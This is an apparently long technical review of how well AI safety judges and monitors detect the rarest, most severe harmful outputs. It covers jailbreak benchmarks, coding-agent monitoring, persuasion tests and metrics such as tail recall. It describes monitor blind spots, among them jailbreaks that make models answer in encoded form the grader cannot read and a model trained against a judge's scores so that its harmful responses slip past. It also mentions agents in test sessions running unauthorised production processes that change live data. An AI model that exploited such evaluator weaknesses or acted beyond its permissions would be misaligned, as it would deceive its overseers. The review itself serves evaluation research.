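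The two error rates also cannot both apply to the benchmark's main results. A panel that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but the panel flagged only 11.1% of responses to the plain requests and 18.7% of responses to the jailbreaks. It must have behaved differently on the benchmark's responses than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled ones came from a different set of models. The 16.4% miss rate may not apply to the benchmark either.

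Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute violation rates are imprecise but still use the panel to grade models relative to one another. The benchmark divides each model's violation rate by that of a fixed reference model, which the same panel scored under the same conditions. They argue that errors common to all the models partly cancel in this comparison, but acknowledge that the cancellation is incomplete if the errors vary between models, attacks or types of harm.

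This argument works better for misses than for false alarms. If the panel misses the same fraction of every model's violations and raises no false alarms, all the rates fall by the same factor and the ratios between them stay correct. False alarms add to every model's rate and push the ratios towards 1. Suppose the reference model violates the standard in 5% of its responses and another model in 20%. With the published error rates, the panel would report about 40% and 47%. It would still rank the two models correctly, but the ratio would fall from 4 to 1.2, which would change the second model's grade on the benchmark's scale from "Poor" to "Good".

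Missed violations skew comparisons when they are more common for some models or types of prompt than for others. Three of the eight models had fewer recorded violations under attack than with plain requests. One possible explanation the researchers consider is that the panel failed to decode some responses, since certain jailbreaks make a model answer in code or another disguised form. If so, those models looked safer under attack than they were because the panel couldn't read some of their harmful answers.

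### Changes in the attack, the model and the topic

An evaluator may also do well on the outputs used to validate it and badly on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from four open-weight models to 100 HarmBench requests, using five attack methods that ranged from simply asking to automated searches over thousands of prompts. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted those rated 3 or higher as harmful.

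The researchers then tested four existing judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to direct requests and as high as 58% on another's. A second judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time for one model's responses, depending on the attack, so changing the threshold would not have helped much. Accuracy also varied by topic, and keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average from below 60% to 70%.

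The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test. New attacks and models may explain part of the gap between that and the near-chance accuracy, but the way the researchers selected responses also explains part of it. They sent a response to human raters only if another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it. The raters judged 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Every harmless response had therefore already misled one judge and was probably difficult for the others too. The near-chance accuracy applies to these disputed responses, and an evaluator's accuracy on all of a model's outputs could be much higher.

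This design measures false alarms well. Of the responses StrongREJECT flagged, 78% were false alarms. Such errors matter most for attacks that try up to 10,000 variations of a request until a judge reports success. In one comparison, an attack of this kind ranked as the most successful before the researchers accounted for false alarms and the least successful afterwards. The study can't measure StrongREJECT's recall because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

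*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the evaluators built into Garak, an open-source program that tries many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often each succeeds. Most of these evaluators follow simple rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then used a language model, Grok-4.1, to score the same responses again. Grok-4.1's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

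To estimate whether the built-in evaluators or Grok-4.1 were right, the researchers used a third evaluator, GPT-5.2, with more detailed instructions. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Across the 22 categories, the built-in evaluators matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The gap was widest for some of the most important attacks, such as requests to write malware, where the figures were 21% and 95%. The built-in evaluators did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some results less accurate.

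Erez and colleagues calculate that a reported success rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points, depending on the evaluator. An error that large would require every mistake in a category to be in the same direction, so the usual error is probably smaller. They report accuracy but not recall.

### Severe cases

Evaluators that rate severity provide better evidence about the rare, most harmful outputs than evaluators that answer yes or no. The largest recent comparison is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), which tested 16 language models as monitors of AI agents that write and run software. An AI system inserted failures, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 sessions. Each monitor rated the severity of the failure from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

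The reference ratings also came from AI models, which were given the details of the inserted failure and produced the ratings through several stages of scoring and review. The staff revised this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases. A monitor can still do well in this test by rating outputs as those models do, whether or not their ratings are right.

The best single monitor, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Under the normal model described earlier, an evaluator with that correlation would find between half and two-thirds of the worst 1.5% of sessions. Sessions with a reference severity of 10 made up the same share, but there were only 45 of them, and Apollo Research did not report recall.

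The paper found that some models underrate severe failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash and several smaller models consistently scored moderate and severe failures too low. Claude models often identified a violation correctly but discounted it because the work seemed local or internal. The paper uses two sessions to illustrate disagreements about severity. In the first, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process without permission and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

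| Session | Reference | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised production run | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Public token saved to a file | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

If a team reviewed every session with a score of 7 or more, only GPT-5.5 of these four would flag the production run, but it rated the trivial session just as highly. A lower threshold would fix the problem for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the production run as worse than the trivial session. It wouldn't help with Sonnet 4.6, which gave both sessions the same score.

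Anthropic's validation of a different judge had more favourable results. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that generates test conversations and rates from 1 to 10 how strongly a model shows an unwanted behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. The team rated 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ratings with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It agreed with people most consistently when its scores were low (1 to 3) or high (7 to 10), and the few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern.

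This is encouraging, but some of the effect comes from the scale itself. Scores near either end have less room for error than middle scores, which can be wrong in both directions, so even a judge that was equally accurate everywhere would tend to agree best at the extremes. The sample is also small for 12 behaviours, and the team had refined the judge's instructions using the mistakes of the two models that came out best. The scores measure how clearly a behaviour is present, which can differ from how much harm it would do.

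Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores hardly changed, but GPT-5's varied more on transcripts with higher average scores. With GPT-5 as the judge, whether a serious case passes the threshold could depend partly on chance.

Other validations collected severity ratings and then merged the levels. The judge in *MHSafeEval* rated counsellors' replies on a severity scale up to 5, but the comparison with experts counted everything from level 2 upwards as harmful. The high recall reported for that judge therefore doesn't show whether it could tell the worst replies from less harmful ones.

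### Using several evaluators

Combining evaluators helps with these misses to the extent that the evaluators make different mistakes. Apollo Research found that averaging the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and that adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These gains are upper limits because the researchers chose the best combinations using the same sessions on which they measured the gains. Averaging different models nearly always worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model, which reduces random variation but not the model's bias.

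The best combinations all included models from different companies. Models from the same company tended to make errors on the same sessions, with correlations between their errors as high as 0.78 for Claude models and 0.76 for GPT models. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than either did with the reference, so a team that took their agreement as confirmation would be overconfident.

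A better average ranking doesn't guarantee better recall at a fixed threshold. For the unauthorised production run, the three models in the best combination gave scores of 5, 6 and 7, which average 6. A team using the average with a threshold of 7 would miss this session, which GPT-5.5 alone would have caught. Using the highest of the three scores would catch it but also flag the harmless token.

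Voting among judges has shown mixed results. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three language models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three alone (89.3%). Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17% and 30%.

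Lee and colleagues give the clearest figures on shared misses. They adjusted Llama Guard 3 to pass on the same share of uncertain cases as Jev, and it confidently missed 10.9% of the 267 harmful responses. If the two evaluators' errors were independent, both would have confidently missed about 3 of the same responses. They both missed 15, so adding Llama Guard 3 removed only half of Jev's confident misses.

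More capable judges may not solve this. The researchers also gave several other language models, including frontier ones, ten responses that human annotators had labelled harmful but Jev had confidently passed. None of the models caught more than one. With only ten cases, a judge that caught one could plausibly have a recall of up to 45% on responses of this kind. The responses were also unusually difficult, because they came from a model that the researchers had trained using Jev's scores as a reward. The result is still a reason for caution if a developer plans to check one AI judge with another.

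### Which studies measure tail recall

None of these studies uses human labels and a stated level of severity to measure what share of the most severe outputs an evaluator flags. The table compares the studies that come closest to doing this with the main studies of ordinary detection.

| Study | Source of reference labels | Main measure | Severity in the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Three annotators | Recall and precision | None |
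| Lee and colleagues | Human annotators | Confident misses | None |
| Maple and colleagues | Mostly one annotator | Misses and false alarms | Two ratings from 0 to 2, merged into yes or no |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Researchers and hired raters | Accuracy on flagged responses | 1 to 5, mostly merged into yes or no |
| Erez and colleagues | An AI verifier | Accuracy | None |
| Apollo Research | Several AI models | Rank correlation and average error | 1 to 10 |
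| Gupta and colleagues | Anthropic researchers | Rank correlation and agreement by score range | 1 to 10 |

The Bloom validation comes closest to testing whether evaluators catch the most harmful outputs, because it compares human and AI ratings separately at the top of the scale, though with few transcripts. Two of the other teams could calculate something similar from data they already have. Apollo Research could take the sessions with a reference severity of 8 or more and count how many each monitor also scored 8 or more. It plans to publish results for yes-or-no detection. Schwinn and colleagues could take the responses that people rated 5 and report how many each of their four judges flagged, but only among responses that StrongREJECT had caught first.

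Ordinary recall is a poor substitute for these figures. An evaluator that finds 900 of 1,000 harmful responses has 90% recall, but the 100 it misses could include all of the 50 worst responses or none of them. Severe harm may be easier to recognise because it is more blatant, or harder because the most dangerous instructions can look like routine technical writing.

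## Deciding which outcomes count as the tail

A tester can't calculate tail recall without first deciding which outputs belong to the tail. The same evaluator may catch every tail item under one definition and none under another. The decision is particularly hard for persuasion, because a text that people call persuasive may leave their beliefs unchanged.

### A fixed level or a top percentage

A tester can define the tail as the outputs whose reference judgement passes a fixed level, such as 4 out of 5 for severity, or as a top percentage, such as the worst 1%. A claim that serious harm is rare needs a fixed level, because the size of the tail then measures how often the model produces serious harm. The worst 1% is always 1% of outputs, even if the model's worst output is a mild insult.

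Defining the tail as a top percentage of scores is useful for comparing evaluators when the scores have no natural unit, as with rankings built from pairwise comparisons. It also fixes the number of tail items. But a coarse scale can leave too many outputs tied at the top. If 4% of outputs get the top rating on a five-point scale, the ratings can't show which of them make up the worst 1% of all outputs.

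Whichever definition the tester chooses, the evaluator needs its own threshold. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models score 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already scored each speech on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The stronger models ranked the speeches similarly to people but gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave speeches by human debaters about 4 on average. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. If a tester set both the human level and the evaluator's threshold at 3, a typical GPT-2 speech would count as a miss. Lowering only the evaluator's threshold would catch many of these speeches.

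### An average or a share of people

Suppose five people read each of four messages promoting a false claim, and a researcher records how far each reader's belief in the claim rises on a ten-point scale.

| Message | Rise in belief for each reader | Mean rise | Readers who moved 3 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3.4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | 80% |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0% |
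| D | 4, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 60% |

If the tail consists of messages with a mean rise of at least 3, it contains only A. If it consists of messages that move more than half of their readers by 3 points or more, it contains B and D but not A. An evaluator that flagged only A would have a tail recall of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

Which outcomes should count as the tail depends on the harm. A developer worried about elections may care most about how many people a message moves. For messages that encourage delusions or violence, a large effect on one reader in a hundred could be worse than a small effect on everyone, and a rule that requires more than half of readers to react would exclude such a message. But observing rare reactions requires a large sample. If a message strongly affects 1% of readers, a researcher needs about 300 readers for a 95% chance of seeing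 at least one strong reaction.

Averaging experts' severity ratings can hide the most harmful replies. If three experts rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the average is only 2.3, even though the third expert may have noticed a working recipe for a poison. A tester could put any reply with at least one 5 in the tail, but then a reply could be included because of one careless rating. Asking the experts to discuss large disagreements is slower but more reliable.

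### A single output or a whole conversation

Single outputs are easier to rate than whole conversations, and each label refers to one text. But some harm builds up over many replies, none of which would look serious alone. A tester who rates only single outputs would find no tail items in such a conversation, even if it left the user much worse off.

Changing the unit also changes the evaluator's error rates. Suppose an evaluator flags 30% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones, its errors are independent, and a conversation counts as flagged if any reply in it does. It would flag 83% of conversations with five harmful replies, but also 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies. In practice, errors within a conversation tend to be related, so both figures would probably be lower. Recall for single replies is therefore a poor guide to recall for conversations, and a tester should measure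 whichever one the safety claim is about.

### Lay or expert raters

Rating technical harm requires experts, because most people can't judge whether instructions for making a dangerous substance would work. Expertise is less useful for judging persuasion. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political professionals did no better than the public at predicting which of 172 campaign messages would persuade voters. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' article on the same research, *No-one is good at judging spin*.

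In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, but all the groups overestimated the effects. A tester can avoid relying on such forecasts by recruiting people from the intended audience and measuring their beliefs before and after they read a message.

### Rated persuasiveness and changed beliefs

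Asking people how persuasive a message is costs much less than measuring its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. But this correlation compares people, while a tester needs to compare messages. If some readers already like a campaign, they might rate all its messages highly and change their minds more after any of them. Ratings and changes of mind would then correlate across readers even if every message worked equally well.

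*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* also points out that improving people's opinion of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. For example, in two pre-tests for *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. But when the researchers tested four messages in three studies of people's intentions to follow health guidelines, none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

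Measured attitudes and intentions are better substitutes for behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes a meta-analysis of studies that each compared two messages. The message that did better on intentions also did better on behaviour in 102 of 109 comparisons, and the same was true for attitudes in 49 of 60. A tester can therefore often use a change in intention or attitude as the reference judgement when measuring behaviour is impractical. However, the studies only compared pairs of messages, so the most persuasive 1% of messages could still differ between the measures.

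### Nine automated tests of persuasion

Automated tests of persuasion also measure different things. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods and ran them on the same fifteen language models. One method measured whether a model could persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, another how much money it could talk a simulated target into donating, and a third how often it could convince a simulated reader of a false answer. GPT-4.1-mini played the audience and GPT-4o the judge wherever a method needed them.

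Seven models each ranked first on at least one method. The researchers excluded one method because its scores were too unreliable, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of the remaining eight methods.

| Rankings compared | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Eight methods, all fifteen models | 0.25 |
| The same, leaving out refused and empty attempts | 0.34 |
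| Eight methods, ten models run locally | 0.35 |
| Eight methods, five frontier models | 0.00 |
| Five methods that test rational persuasion | 0.56 |
| Three methods that test manipulation | 0.03 |

Random error explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the mean only from 0.25 to 0.29. The zero for frontier models is rough because it comes from only five models. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation is also tentative, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for the 18 ways they had grouped the methods.

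Some of the agreement between rankings came from the models' general ability. When the researchers removed the part of each ranking that two standard capability tests could predict, the mean correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The meat test used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the model rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30. Because rankings can depend on the audience in this way, a definition of the tail should specify the audience.

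Refusals had a large effect because the main analysis scored them as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, so it ranked last in that game regardless of its ability. Indirect refusals were harder to detect. In the test with false answers, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued for the false claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

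An average can therefore make a model look unpersuasive even when its rare compliant outputs are among the most persuasive. If GPT-5.6 Sol argued as instructed in 36% of attempts and the rest had no effect, its overall success rate would be about 33%. A model that complied in 88% of attempts and succeeded in 63% of those would score 55%. Refusals make persuasive outputs rarer but don't show whether an evaluator would recognise them. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success.

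These results compare whole models, and a simulated audience provided most of the scores. They show that the choice of task matters a great deal, but they don't show which individual texts an evaluator would miss.

### AI judgements of persuasive texts

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tests AI judgements of individual texts. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the mark. The researchers left out cases where the poster changed their view only after further discussion. Eight language models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

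The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, the published error shares also give each model's recall. GLM-4.7 correctly flagged 38% of the successful replies and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly flagged 84% but wrongly flagged 75%. Flagging replies at random at the same overall rates would have caught 33% and 80% of the successful ones, so neither model did much better than chance.

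The errors were partly systematic. People responded better to replies that introduced new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. An evaluator with these tendencies would be most likely to miss arguments that introduce new content or appeal to emotion. Like the safety judges above, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. All eight became less likely to say that a reply had succeeded when the researchers reworded the task to ask them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers.

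The forum labels record real changes of mind, but only the original poster's. A reply that didn't convince the original poster might have convinced most other readers, and the labels don't show how much anyone's view changed.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) collected many more judgements of each text in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, but these were judgements of how persuasive the text seemed. They showed 288 people pairs of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and asked which argument in each pair was more persuasive. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.118. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 72% of the 50 pairs, and its choices correlated at 0.493 with the share of people who preferred each argument.

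The researchers removed one participant at a time and checked whether the judge's ratings or that person's agreed more with everyone else's. The judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the judge could replace a single rater on this topic, but one rater is a poor guide to what most people think.

None of these studies reports how many of the most persuasive texts an evaluator finds. Bamberger and colleagues chose pairs to cover small, medium and large differences in the judge's own scores, so their sample doesn't show how well the judge finds the best arguments. The claim that evaluators miss highly persuasive texts therefore rests on overall correlations, such as this judge's 0.493, and on theory, such as the normal model described earlier. Researchers could test the claim directly with the debate speeches, by counting how many of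 the 63 speeches that people rated highest each AI judge also put in its top 63.

### Noise in human ratings

Even a second group of people would not find all the items that the first group put in the tail. An item's average rating from three people depends partly on which three people rated it, so choosing the items with the highest averages favours those whose raters happened to score them high. When new people rate these items, the scores move back towards the overall average, an effect called regression to the mean.

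The size of the effect depends on how closely raters agree. If c is the correlation between two individual raters and each panel has k raters, the correlation between the averages of two panels is

R = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

With three raters and c = 0.44, R is 0.70. Under the normal model, items in the first panel's top 1% score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on average. A second panel would give the same items an average of 1.87, below its own top-1% cutoff of 2.33. Its tail recall, the share of those items it also puts in its top 1%, would be 27%.

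An evaluator can do better than the second panel because its scores can have less random error. If its score always equalled the average of an unlimited number of raters, its correlation with the first panel would be the square root of R, or 0.84, and it would find about 43% of that panel's top 1%. Under these assumptions, an evaluator could be expected to do better only if it could predict the quirks of the particular raters. A reported recall of 40% may look poor, but it would be close to the best achievable.

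Noise also distorts prevalence when the tail is defined by a fixed threshold. Random error spreads the ratings out, which pushes extra items over a high threshold. In the same example, 1% of items pass the threshold with three raters, but only about 0.27% would pass it with unlimited raters. A tester would overestimate how often the model produces serious harm, and then count as misses many items that didn't belong in the tail.

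The pandemic research may include a case of regression. One message appeared to increase people's intentions to follow health guidelines, but when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They suggest that either the earlier result was a false positive or public opinion had since hardened.

A tester can estimate the human ceiling from existing ratings if each item has several raters:

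1. Divide each item's raters at random into two equal halves.
2. Average the ratings in each half, and use one half's averages to define the tail.
3. Count the share of those tail items that the other half also puts in the tail.
4. Score the evaluator against the same tail, with the same number of flags.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

The debate data has fifteen ratings per speech, enough for two panels of seven. With only three raters per item, one panel would have a single rater and the estimate would be very rough. The ChangeMyView labels can't be split because each reply has only one judge.

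Half-sized panels are noisier than full ones, so the overlap between halves underestimates the overlap between two full panels. Setting k = 2 in the formula and using the correlation between the halves as c corrects for this. If the halves correlate at 0.70, two full panels would correlate at 0.82. Under the normal model, their overlap in the top 10% would be 59%, compared with 47% for the halves. The method cannot detect errors that all the raters share. If none of them recognises a dangerous chemical procedure, both halves will rate it harmless.

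Adding raters can remove much of the noise in ratings, even when individual raters barely agree. In the study of plastics arguments, about 58 people judged each pair. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.89 for panels of that size but only 0.29 for panels of three. If ratings of single arguments were equally noisy, a second panel of three would place only about a fifth of the first panel's top 10% in its own top 10%.

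If that many ratings would cost too much, a tester can use a small panel to find candidates and a larger, fresh panel to decide which belong in the tail. Only the fresh panel's ratings should count in that decision, because the first panel's ratings helped select the candidates. The fresh panel also needs to rate some of the items the first panel passed over, since the first panel will have missed some tail items by chance.

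### Outputs with several reasonable ratings

More raters don't help when each rater can see more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when instructions are vague or context is missing. For example, a sarcastic comment could reasonably be read as either toxic or harmless. Most rating tasks still force people to choose one label, and developers then combine these into a single "gold" label that they treat as correct.

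When raters must choose one label, their choices don't show whether they also found another label reasonable. Suppose half of the raters label each of two comments toxic. For the first comment, half are sure it is toxic and the rest are sure it isn't. For the second, every rater thinks both labels are reasonable and picks one at random. If raters could select every label they found reasonable, 50% would accept "toxic" for the first comment and 100% for the second. A developer who wants to catch anything that most people could reasonably consider toxic should put only the second in the tail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases unless raters have instructions for which label to choose whenever they find more than one reasonable.

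Letting raters select several labels instead of one can greatly change which replies count as the tail. Suppose 20% of raters label a reply "harmful" when they must choose one label, and 30% of those who chose "harmless" would also have accepted "harmful". Then 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44% of raters consider "harmful" reasonable. With a cutoff of 40%, the reply belongs to the tail if raters can select several labels, but not if they must choose one.

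When more than one label is reasonable, AI judges choose differently from one another, and probably from people, so a judge can match human labels well for the wrong reasons. One study tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On the toxic-comment task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the labels people chose when they had to pick only one, while Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the reference included every label that people might find reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

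These reversals depend on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced human choices, so the researchers modelled those other labels using a range of values measured in the AI judges. The results show that forced choices could lead a developer to pick a poor judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to write instructions that settle the doubtful cases, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. For harmful advice, researchers might tell raters to mark a reply as severe if any reasonable reader could follow it and cause serious injury. For persuasion, they might ask readers to report their belief in a specific claim before and after reading, which avoids having to define "persuasive". Where doubts remain, raters can select every label they consider reasonable,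 although this takes more effort.

Developers who already have a large set of forced choices can still use it. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to estimate how the two were related, and judges selected with that estimate did almost as well as those selected with complete information.

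## Choosing measures of performance on the tail

Once a team has defined the tail and labelled some outputs, it has to decide how to measure the evaluator's performance. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 outputs, 20 of them in the tail, and reviewers have time to read 50. The team is choosing between evaluators A and B, each of which would send reviewers the 50 outputs it scores highest.

| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
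|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with human ratings | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tail items among the 50 flagged | 6 | 15 |
| Tail recall | 30% | 75% |
| Precision | 12% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Flag rate | 5% | 5% |

Evaluator A finds about as many tail items as the normal model predicts from its correlation. Evaluator B finds far more than predicted. It recognises severe harm well but ranks the other 980 outputs badly, and the correlation depends almost entirely on those 980. A team that chose by correlation would pick A and miss 14 of the 20 tail items, while B would miss 5.

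Tail recall settles this case, but other decisions need other measures.

| Measure | Formula | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Tail recall at a fixed flag rate | flagged tail items / all tail items | Which evaluator to use with a given number of reviewers |
| Tail recall by tail size | the same, for the worst 5%, 1%, 0.1% and so on | Whether to trust the evaluator on rarer harm |
| Precision among the top k | tail items among the k highest scores / k | Whether the flags are worth reviewing |
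| Partial area under the ROC curve, up to false-positive rate f | (1/f) × ∫ recall(u) du, for u from 0 to f | Which evaluator to develop before fixing a threshold |
| Severity-weighted recall | total severity of flagged tail items / total severity of all tail items | How much harm a review could address |
| Average under-scoring | mean of (human score − evaluator score) in the top severity band | Whether to lower the threshold or recalibrate |
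| Top-weighted rank correlation | τ_AP, defined below | Whether the evaluator can order the leading items |

### Recall, precision and tail size

Tail recall at a fixed flag rate is the best main measure for most teams, because they can set the flag rate to match the number of outputs their reviewers can read. If the tail contains more outputs than the evaluator can flag at that rate, even a perfect evaluator can't reach 100% recall. With only 20 tail items, each one changes recall by five percentage points, so the result needs a confidence interval.

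Precision among the top k adds nothing to the comparison of A and B. Both flag 50 outputs from the same test set, so precision is recall multiplied by 20/50 and can't exceed 40%. A team can measure precision by labeling only the flagged outputs, but those labels don't show how many harmful outputs the evaluator missed.

Plotting recall against tail size shows whether performance changes as harm gets rarer, but the shape of the curve depends on how many outputs the evaluator flags at each tail size. The table shows the two common ways to set that number, for an evaluator that follows the normal model with a correlation of 0.5.

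| Tail | Recall when flagging the top 5% | Recall when flagging as many outputs as the tail contains |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 24% | 24% |
| Worst 1% | 36% | 13% |
| Worst 0.1% | 52% | 5% |

With a fixed number of flags, recall rises as the tail shrinks, because the remaining items are more extreme and the threshold stays the same. Recall falls if the number of flags shrinks with the tail. A developer could truthfully present the same evaluator as getting better or worse on rarer harm, so the plot should show the flag rate at every point. The smallest tails on either curve will also contain very few items.

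### The useful part of the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots tail recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen tail item scores higher than a randomly chosen item outside the tail. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011), a paper on checking weather forecasts, points out that picking a convenient threshold can't improve this area, because the area covers all thresholds.

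The area under the ROC curve covers every threshold, but most thresholds are useless in practice. Suppose evaluator C flags 20% of tail items at any false-positive rate up to 5%, and all of them at higher rates. Evaluator D flags 80% at any false-positive rate below 100%. C's area is 0.96 and D's is 0.80, but a team that can't tolerate a false-positive rate above 5% would catch four times as many tail items with D.

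The partial area covers only false-positive rates up to f, the highest rate the team can handle. Dividing it by f gives the average recall over that range, which is 20% for C and 80% for D. Random flagging would average 2.5%. The team should base f on how many outputs it can review, since a 5% false-positive rate means about 50,000 unnecessary reviews per million outputs. Because the partial area is an average, an evaluator can score well on it while catching almost no harmful outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Once a team has fixed its threshold, recall at that threshold is more informative.

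### Severity-weighted recall and under-scoring

Ordinary recall counts every tail item equally. Now suppose that one of the five items B missed carries half of the total harm. If the other 19 have a weight of 1 each, this one has a weight of 19, and the total is 38. B's recall is still 75%, but its severity-weighted recall is 15/38, or 39%. The result for A depends on whether it found that item:

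- If A missed it too, A's severity-weighted recall is 6/38, or 16%.
- If it was one of A's six, the figure is (5 + 19)/38, or 63%, and A now looks better than B.

One output can therefore reverse the comparison. The reversal may be right if that output is as harmful as the other 19 together, but a single output gives the team little evidence about which evaluator would catch the next one like it. Reporting both kinds of recall and describing the worst misses is safer than choosing one number.

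The weights are also a judgement. On a five-point scale, using the ratings themselves as weights makes a 5 count 1.25 times as much as a 4. A team that thinks each level is ten times worse than the last would make a 5 count ten times as much as a 4. The team should fix the weights before it sees the results. It should also exclude outputs below the tail, because even a weight of 0.1 for each of the other 980 would add 98 to the total, and the measure would mostly reflect mild harm.

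Average under-scoring measures how far the evaluator's scores fall below people's on the most severe outputs, provided that both use the same scale. If the evaluator scores nearly all of these outputs slightly too low, a lower threshold would catch them. But the average can hide outputs that the evaluator misses completely. For example, if people rate every tail output 5 and outputs scoring 4 or more are flagged, an evaluator that gives every tail output a 4 under-scores by 1.0 on average but misses none. An evaluator that gives 80% of them a 5 and the rest a 1 under-scores by only 0.8 but misses a fifth of the tail.

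Some under-scoring is also unavoidable. An evaluator can't score above 5, the top of the scale, so it can only err downward on items that people rated 5. Even without that limit, a good evaluator would look too lenient when judged only on the outputs that people rated highest, a problem well known in weather forecasting.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it and pay less attention to how many false alarms the same forecaster raised. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a deliberately bad forecast look better than the best possible one.

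In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of the predictable part. Outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecast equals the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecast is always 0, and the "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
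|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

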